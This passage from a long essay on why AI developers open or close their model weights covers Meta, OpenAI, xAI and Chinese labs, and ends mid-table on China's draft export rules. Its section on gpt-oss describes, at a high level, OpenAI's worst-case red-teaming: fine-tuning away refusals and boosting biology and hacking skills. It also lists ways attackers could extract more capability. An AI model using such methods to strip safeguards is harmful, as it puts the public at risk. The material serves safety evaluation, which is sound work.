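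Llama 4 had already weakened Meta's position. After its release in April 2025, users complained of uneven quality, which Meta attributed to software bugs. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts critics' allegations that the training data contained test questions. Meta denied having trained on test sets. Zuckerberg then reorganised the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang to lead it, as part of a $14 billion investment in Wang's company, Scale AI.

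A disappointing model explains why Zuckerberg wanted new staff and a fresh start, but not why the next model was closed. Lerner and Tirole's reasoning favors an open release, since a company that has fallen behind gives up little by publishing.

The cost of catching up is a better explanation. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint podcast, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models, to spend $100 billion or $200 billion. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The money pays for data centres that Meta also uses for other things, so it is not the cost of training one model. Even so, a company spending that much has a strong reason to look for income besides advertising.

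Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, using it in its own apps and offering selected partners a private preview of an API. It already planned to release a version under an open-source licence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Wang told Bloomberg in a June interview that Meta had kept Muse Spark proprietary because early training revealed elevated risks, including biological ones. He also acknowledged that the model trailed competitors at coding. Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models* summarises the interview.

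Outside observers mostly saw commercial motives. The Next Web (2026) said the "more candid reading" was that open models give up a competitive advantage, because rivals can see a developer's innovations. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* described a deliberate move towards models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. Neither had evidence from inside Meta, but Zuckerberg's remark to investors supports The Next Web's reading, and Meta's later products support The Nightly's.

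By the summer of 2026 Meta was selling access to its models through its Meta Model API. It also sells subscriptions to a coding tool, Muse Code. Tunguz lists the standard price of Muse Spark 1.3 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* gives lower prices for the preceding version, $0.10 and $0.20, for customers who let Meta train its models on their requests and the answers.

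This discount gives Meta another way to learn from outsiders. Meta once hoped that people who downloaded Llama would find faults and suggest improvements, but it receives no data when they run the downloaded weights. Customers on the cheaper plan supply examples with every request. Meta therefore has less need to publish a model to learn how people use it, although hosted access cannot replace the tools that outsiders write for models they can inspect.

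### Open models again

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model it had derived from the much larger Muse Spark. Glimmer can run on a laptop, and its Apache 2.0 licence has no clause about large competitors. Meta also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks".

Zuckerberg accompanied the release with an essay of about 6,500 words. He argued that powerful AI should not belong to a handful of companies and that American open models needed help against Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he also asked the US government to reduce restrictions on training data, which he said put American developers at a disadvantage. Reducing them would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones.

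In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote less about Meta's own interests than he had in the 2024 letter. By PPC Land's count, he used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never mentioned advertising. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as writing that Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". By this account, Meta paused because its new team needed time, a separate reason from the safety concern and the worry about competitors.

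Many commentators thought Meta was releasing open models again because it was losing to competitors. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the releases as a new start for a struggling AI strategy. But this doesn't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, when it was also behind, as Wang admitted about coding.

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Wang described as a true frontier model in The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). This was Meta's own assessment, which outsiders had not yet tested. Meta kept Muse Wonder for its subscription products. On 15 October, 66 days after the August promise, it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. By then Meta had a better model to sell, so it had less to lose by giving away the older one.

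Meta also tried to protect its sales through the licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The main limit, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, is that a company must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model through an API if it and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million in the past 12 months.

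The Llama clause depended on how many users a company had, whatever it did with the model. The new clause applies to hosting the model for paying customers and begins at a far lower threshold. It addresses the problem DeepSeek had when other companies hosted DeepSeek-V3 without owing it anything, because Meta can now demand payment from any sizable host. Meta still lets developers train smaller models on Muse Spark Open's outputs, so here it seems more concerned about companies that resell its model than about those that train on its outputs.

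### Did Meta change its mind?

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta would stop publishing its models if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. He can therefore claim that his principle is the same as before, although Meta's practice has changed. In 2024 Meta published its best model. In October 2026 Wang said that Meta generally does not openly release its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

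Safety may partly explain this. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and reported that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. It would be sensible to delay release for six months to work on a model with worrying biological abilities. But the extra training is a weak safeguard because people with the weights can undo it. If biological risk kept Muse Spark closed in April, Meta needs to show that the published version lacks the dangerous knowledge or adds little to what people can get elsewhere. Meta published detailed results with the weights, but it made the irreversible release before publishing the full evaluation report, which it said would be available soon.

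The worry that large models are useful only to competitors also seems weaker for Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, yet Meta says it runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. It uses only 42 billion of its weights at a time, so it is much faster than it would be if it used them all. Seven hosting platforms offered it on the first day. The worry may still apply to Muse Wonder, which is larger and costs more to run.

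Commercial interest explains more of Meta's record than safety or falling behind does. Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it was the best model it had to sell, published a small model that competes little with its paid services, and opened a version of Muse Spark only after a stronger model was ready. A licence condition based on revenue has no obvious safety purpose. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter depended most on the premise that Meta did not sell access to its models. Once Meta did sell access, it had, by his own argument, the same reason as OpenAI to keep its best model closed.

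Meta probably also closed Muse Spark to keep it from competitors, though this motive is hard to separate from the wish for income, because a rival that copies a model also takes its customers. Wang's later comments suggest that Meta accepts this loss for models below its best. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes foreign adoption, which is close to Zuckerberg's old hope of setting the standard.

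Meta has said it wants to keep offering good open models alongside its closed ones. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that in August Meta also promised to let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. Meta did not mention the directors when it announced Muse Spark Open in October, and it has kept Muse Wonder proprietary.

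## OpenAI: from withholding GPT-2 to publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, had to decide whether to release a language model in 2019, four years before Meta did. On 14 February it announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the model's 1.5 billion weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper on how GPT-2 worked and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data and training code.

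GPT-2 was weak by later standards. On familiar topics it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called withholding the weights an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what to publish.

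### Nine months in stages

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and pause after each to look for misuse. MIT Technology Review describes this as a revision of OpenAI's original stance, so the February plan did not include the stages.

| Date in 2019 | Weights | Share of the full model | How credible readers found its text (out of 10) |
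|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI could not take back any version it had published, but it could decide not to publish the next one. In August, it wrote that misuse of the 774-million-weight version, or a worrying result from one of its research partners, might change its plan to publish the full model. Four universities and institutes were studying the models for OpenAI. Cornell University ran the survey that produced the credibility scores, and OpenAI cited the small rise in those scores between the last two versions as a reason to publish the full model.

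OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019) and reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low a rate for anyone to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

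This is weak evidence that the fears were mistaken, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the versions they had downloaded, and the version it was most worried about wasn't public until November. It is equally weak evidence that the delay prevented any harm.

The delay also could not work for long, because others were building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy later that month. When OpenAI released the full model in November, people could already get a similar one elsewhere. OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2, so it lost no income by releasing it.

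### Why OpenAI stopped publishing

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the next model. In June 2020 it began selling access through an API instead. It said the income would pay for research and it could cut off customers who misused the model.

OpenAI's founders had expected to become more secretive. On 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind wrote to Elon Musk, one of the founders, that publishing AI openly might increase the danger to the world, and pointed him to an essay. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk the essay argued that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous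 person with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI first.

Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that the company did not have to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied that he agreed.

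When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted this email to show that he had agreed to the change. The main text of its post ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment. That clause gives a self-interested reason for the early openness, the same one that Bostrom, and Lerner and Tirole, had identified, whereas Sutskever's reason for later secrecy was safety.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to become less open. According to the same post, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, while the non-profit raised less than about $135 million in total from donors. They needed investors, who expect income, and OpenAI later earned that income by selling access to its models.

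When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld more than the weights. The technical report also left out the model's size, its design, its training data and the computing power used. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. His ranking is plausible, because details such as the number of weights would help a company build a competing model but would be of no use to a fraudster. Secrecy about design could still serve safety by slowing a race between developers, which was Bostrom's concern, but it does little to prevent the misuse that OpenAI feared in 2019.

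OpenAI also considered publishing a model to hurt its competitors. On 1 October 2022 Altman proposed to its board that it release a model about as capable as GPT-3 and small enough to run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, which had just published the image generator Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the email from the same lawsuit quoted in Willison (2026). A model as capable as GPT-3, by then more than two years old, had lost much of its value to OpenAI, but a start-up might still have hoped to sell a similar one. OpenAI did not release such a model for almost three years.

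### The return to open weights

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* points out that their Apache 2.0 licence lets people use the models commercially and train other models on their outputs.

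OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of its paid models, on reasoning tests while running on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one performed about as well as o3-mini and needed only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI argued that open models would help people who couldn't afford closed ones and would spread AI built in the United States on "democratic" lines. It also described them as complements to its hosted models, and said the paid API remained the best option for customers who wanted to work with images or use built-in tools.

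Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, observed that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself. Altman called gpt-oss the result of billions of dollars of research, but a competitor who downloads the weights gets only one product of that research. OpenAI did not publish the training data or training software. The final training run for the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

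### Training the model to do harm

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but this is a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk, because anyone can train it to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers instead acted as attackers and made the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

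OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist questions, some of them written with outside experts. The model was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had its stronger model o3 insert errors into real procedures for gpt-oss to practise on. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and reserved the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

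The researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules call High. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also wanted to know whether publishing the model would add much to what people could already do with open-weight models.

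| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
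| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks to break into | Both failed unless given hints | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too. In cybersecurity the extra training made hardly any difference. The model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for reasons not specific to cybersecurity, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

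The comparison with other open-weight models is less clear. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of them in biology, but Wallace and colleagues had not given DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 the same harmful training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. Without web access, the ordinary gpt-oss was close to at least one existing model on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

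OpenAI showed its testing methods to the evaluation organisation METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that these reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. The reviewers could criticise the tests, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided what the results meant.

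These tests were much more relevant to an irreversible release than a count of refusals, but they still measured performance on questions and exercises, most of them harmless substitutes for dangerous work. Nobody tested whether gpt-oss would help a novice get further in a laboratory.

### "No worse than what is already out"

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with "a moving target" under its own internal rules. OpenAI did change the comparison during testing. It had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through. It then cited those two models' abilities as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

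Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully say it has added very little, but together they have raised the score by 30 points, possibly past the level at which they would all have called release dangerous.

The comparison is still worth making, because withholding a model prevents almost no harm if a criminal can already download an equally useful one. But the comparison sets no upper limit on risk, so a developer also needs a fixed threshold. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of risk without any clear jump. OpenAI had a fixed threshold, High, and found that gpt-oss was below it. The objection is therefore stronger against a developer that relies on the comparison alone, or that moves its threshold when a model approaches it.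 Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), by contrast, argues against OpenAI's caution. If developers publish only models that trail their best ones, it argues, everyone who needs a leading model will have to rent it from a few large companies. It recommends allowing open release by default and restricting it only on good evidence of unacceptable risk. That evidence may arrive only after a model's weights have been released, which can't be undone, so a rule that would be sensible for most software is less suitable for weights.

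### Does obsolescence explain the release?

The timing of gpt-oss fits the idea that developers publish models they can no longer earn much from. OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days after gpt-oss, and GPT-5 replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT. If OpenAI had published a model close to o4-mini in April, when o4-mini was new, it would have competed with one of OpenAI's own best products.

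OpenAI trained gpt-oss specially for release, and by August 2025 it had not published GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, all of which were far more out of date. Obsolescence alone therefore does not explain the release. A developer loses less by releasing an obsolete model, but it still needs a reason to do so. Altman's 2022 email contains one such reason, and competition from DeepSeek was probably another in 2025. Training a model for release also let OpenAI choose what to reveal, whereas the weights of a former product might have exposed design choices that it was still using.

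xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023, is a better example of a developer publishing what it no longer needs. Musk promised in March 2024 to release Grok that week, and xAI published the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March, eleven days before it announced Grok-1.5. He had sued OpenAI for abandoning openness less than three weeks earlier, so he had a reason besides the model's age. In February 2025 he said that xAI would publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months. It did so on 23 August, by which time it had already launched Grok 4. Musk then promised Grok 3 in about six months. Promises like these cost xAI little, since each month of delay reduces what it gives up, but the delay also leaves outsiders with a less useful model.

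How quickly a model becomes obsolete depends partly on how soon others give away something as good. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, current in September 2026, that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, close to the three months that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model in December. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI models can complete, with length measured by the time a skilled person takes. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

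Epoch estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was also falling quickly, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Even at the slowest of these rates, the price halves about every four months, which is faster than profit shrank in the invented example of when to release. Developers also undercut their own models. On 29 September 2026, weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent for a fifth of the price.

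OpenAI has not published open-weight models often, though its short lead would seem to give it good reason to. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models derived from gpt-oss that sort content according to a written policy. Its announcements from 22 September to 4 November 2026 include several new language models, none with open weights. OpenAI can keep earning money from a model that is no longer the best by selling it cheaply to customers who already use its service.

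### An old model can become more dangerous

An old model loses commercial value when a better or cheaper one appears, but it doesn't lose its usefulness to criminals in the same way. A model that could help someone write a working computer virus when it was new can still do so after its developer stops selling it.

gpt-oss may even become more useful to attackers over time. Wallace and colleagues, who used simple tools and fairly small sets of training examples, list several ways an attacker might get more out of the model than they did, such as dividing a task among several copies of it, connecting it to specialist hacking software, or training it on biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Researchers will keep improving these methods for newer models, and people will be able to apply many of the improvements to gpt-oss. OpenAI's finding in August 2025 that gpt-oss was below High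 therefore did not account for later methods.

Cheaper computing helps an attacker too. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the altered model's results that it would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed, but that a well-funded group might manage them when privately searching published code for flaws. Those attempts become cheaper as the price of running the model falls. Gpt-oss-120b was still benefiting from new hardware a year after its release, when OpenAI used it to demonstrate its own chip in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

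Obsolescence can still reduce the harm a release adds, because criminals have no reason to use an old model if they can download a better one. This depends on other developers continuing to publish model weights. If they all kept their newer models closed, with safeguards and the power to cut people off, an old open-weight model would remain the most capable one that nobody could control, long after its developer had stopped earning anything from it.

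## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot: why Chinese developers publish their models

DeepSeek, whose R1 model prompted Altman's remark about the wrong side of history, is one of several Chinese developers that give away models close to the frontier. In the summer of 2026 nearly all the largest and best open-weight models came from China, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the technology analyst firm RedMonk. The Chinese developers are in different businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had no outside investors until 2026, Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Moonshot AI is a start-up that depends on selling hosted access and subscriptions to its own models.

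### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a July 2024 interview, a Chinese journalist asked him how a business could protect its innovations if it gave them away. *Deepseek*, published by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, translates his answer. He said that the advantages of staying closed "are temporary" when a technology is changing so fast, and that secrecy had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, whose work on each model gives them experience that a competitor cannot get by downloading it.

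Liang also thought that publishing helped DeepSeek attract such people. He said that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and that a company earns respect by contributing. In MR Online's translation of this answer, he says outright that open source "attracts talent", the motive Sutskever had mentioned to Musk in 2016.

The two translations also differ on what DeepSeek loses by publishing: nothing in ChinaTalk's version, and nothing significant in MR Online's. The second claim is easier to believe, because publishing saves competitors some of the time and money that Liang said, in the same interview, it takes to copy a technology.

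DeepSeek could afford that loss. Liang said money had never been a problem, but the bans on shipping advanced chips to China were. He had little interest in building products and hoped other companies would build them on DeepSeek's models while his staff did research. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI had, he said it would not.

DeepSeek earns money from models that it gives away. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses a document, leaked in July 2026, that appears to be the minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. According to the document, most of DeepSeek's revenue comes from businesses. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets businesses run its models on their own machines without paying DeepSeek, so ChinaTalk concludes that the paying customers must be using the API. Liang apparently gave the investors a hypothetical figure of hundreds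 of millions of dollars for that year's business revenue.

### Alibaba

Alibaba has a more conventional reason to publish, since free Qwen models bring customers to its cloud. RedMonk thinks this is partly why Alibaba has worked harder on its own models than Amazon or Microsoft, which also sell cloud computing.

Alibaba doesn't need to publish its best model to attract these customers, and it has increasingly withheld its best ones. Alderson observed in June 2026, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, that Alibaba was releasing more models first, or only, through its API. Alibaba then published Qwen 3.8-Max in two sizes, one with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and one with 2.4 trillion under a licence that restricts commercial use. In November it launched its newest flagship Qwen without publishing the weights, the Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson reported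 in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

This is much like Meta's arrangement in October 2026, with a small model for free and the strongest one for sale.

### Moonshot

Moonshot's decision to publish is harder to explain. On 16 July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China (2026) reported that within a day K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for building web pages, a first for a Chinese model. On broader tests K3 was near the frontier but not at it. RedMonk places it behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index, about level with the older Claude Opus 4.8. It ranks tenth on an index of more practical tasks, according to RedMonk.

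Habibi finds that companies have less reason to release a model near the frontier, which would suggest that Moonshot should have kept K3 closed. Moonshot has no cloud business or advertising that would gain from a free model, so it has to earn its money from services connected with the model itself. The newsletter AI Proem lists several services that open-weight developers can sell besides API access, including training the model further for a customer's needs and help running it efficiently.

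K3's size gives Moonshot some commercial protection. Hardly anyone can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights on their own machines, so most users have to pay a company to host it. Moonshot is an obvious choice, though other companies can host it too. RedMonk estimates that using K3 costs about half as much as using Opus 4.8 and a third as much as using Fable 5.

Alderson reports that the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which preceded K3, requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.6" prominently in its product. This brings Moonshot publicity but no money. According to RedMonk, the K3 licence is more restrictive than the one for K2. Moonshot probably released K3 partly as an advertisement, since publishing a leading model makes a start-up known to developers who would otherwise never have tried its service.

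### Why a follower gains more than a leader

Suppose, as in the invented example of when to release, that publishing a model brings its developer 30 in other profits. A leading developer that could earn 100 by selling access instead would lose 70 by publishing. A follower with a weaker model might earn only 20 from access, so publishing would leave it 10 better off.

Chinese developers also earn less from closed models because many foreign customers do not want to send their data to a Chinese company. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* noted in early 2025 that regulators around the world were worried about how DeepSeek handled sensitive user data. A European bank that shares this worry will not pay for DeepSeek's API, however good the model is. But if DeepSeek publishes the weights, the bank can run the model on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

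ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) similarly argues that Chinese developers in general gave up revenue by publishing their weights and designs, but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. This helps to explain Moonshot's release of K3. If foreign customers distrust a Chinese developer's servers, the developer may earn no more from them with a strong model than with a much weaker one, so it has less to lose by publishing the strong one.

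Even if the bank ran the model locally, it would still have to consider whether training had left political bias or hidden flaws in the weights. It could at least test its own copy for as long as it liked.

The chip shortage probably also gives developers less to lose by publishing. A developer that lacks the computers to serve more customers loses little when another company serves them.

A developer that trails its competitors has less reason to publish its models as it catches up and customers come to trust it. If it could earn 60 instead of 20 from a closed model, the same release would cost it 30.

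### How widely people use Chinese models

Ding and Anderson report that Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company may download it once and serve the model to a million customers. Hugging Face also hosts more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives, but that count doesn't measure use either.

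Marketplace figures measure use more directly. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models' share of business use on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. This comparison has the same limitations as the earlier OpenRouter figures. The private use it omits may be especially large here, since customers who distrust Chinese servers can run the models themselves.

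Some companies and governments have built their own models on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese company Rakuten launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, and a model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja are both based on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese weights have thus reached countries that might hesitate to buy a Chinese service, but these cases do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba earned anything, or that Rakuten would otherwise have chosen an American closed model.

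Many businesses and government bodies in China connected DeepSeek to their internal systems after R1 appeared in 2025. ChinaTalk considers much of this a fad, although some of the businesses apparently became lasting customers. A company's announcement that it has adopted a model is therefore weak evidence that it still uses the model a year later.

Criminals use the models too. Ding and Anderson write that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

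### The pressure to close

Chinese developers have to pay for increasingly expensive training while giving away the result. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, put the objection bluntly at a conference in 2025, as RedMonk quotes him: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." (Amazon has since released an open-weight model, Ergo.)

Competing hosts make it harder for a developer to recover the cost of training a model. Alderson writes that dozens of companies offer open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of what frontier models cost per token. Moonshot has to recover the cost of training K3 from what it charges, while other hosts only have to cover the cost of running it. A developer can respond by restricting the licence, as Moonshot and Alibaba have done, or by delaying the release of the weights. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically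 published weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often took a hundred days or more. Two weeks gives a developer very little time as the only seller, so a longer delay would be an early sign that Chinese developers were becoming less willing to share their models.

Investors may also want more income. In early 2025 Liang reportedly hesitated to take outside money because it might change DeepSeek's practice of giving its models away. In May 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). Liang put in 40% of the money himself, which presumably limits the other investors' influence.

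According to the leaked minutes, Liang told investors that growth in business sales could soon make DeepSeek profitable and prepare it for a stock listing. After the leak, he reportedly paused a new funding round and postponed the listing. Shareholders in a listed DeepSeek might well ask why so many businesses use its models without paying. So far there is no sign that Liang has given in to such pressure. Alderson notes that DeepSeek's licences have become more permissive while others have tightened theirs.

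Government money may relieve some of this pressure. RedMonk says China helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, partly through a national AI investment fund of about $8 billion. But Liang told his investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if the company failed. ChinaTalk suspects he mainly wanted to reassure them that he would manage the money carefully.

### Xi's encouragement and the export rules

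The Chinese government has encouraged open models while looking for ways to control them. On 8 July 2026 The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*).

Nine days later, and one day after the launch of K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that this was part of the first of four principles in the speech, and that the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable. Some listeners concluded that the government had settled on openness, but Webster thinks it insists on both principles and had not yet decided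 how to reconcile them.

China has its own reasons to like open models. Homeland Security News Wire argues that they stimulate innovation at home, give China influence in countries that build on them, and can be exported without a licence. The government may soon end this last advantage for the strongest models.

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. The draft would ban the export of some AI technologies, such as advanced tools for generating malicious code, and require a licence for others, including the weights of very strong models.

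ChinaTalk explains that a model would count as very strong if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had met the first condition. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen 3.8 models meet the second. A developer could stay just under 2 trillion weights, but the rule would still cover a good enough model because of its ranking. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The article describes the rule as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information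 whose leak could endanger security or the economy. If that is a separate requirement, the rule could cover far fewer models.

The commerce ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), explain what would happen to a restricted model when foreigners use it.

| How foreigners would get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or hosted software | No export licence needed |
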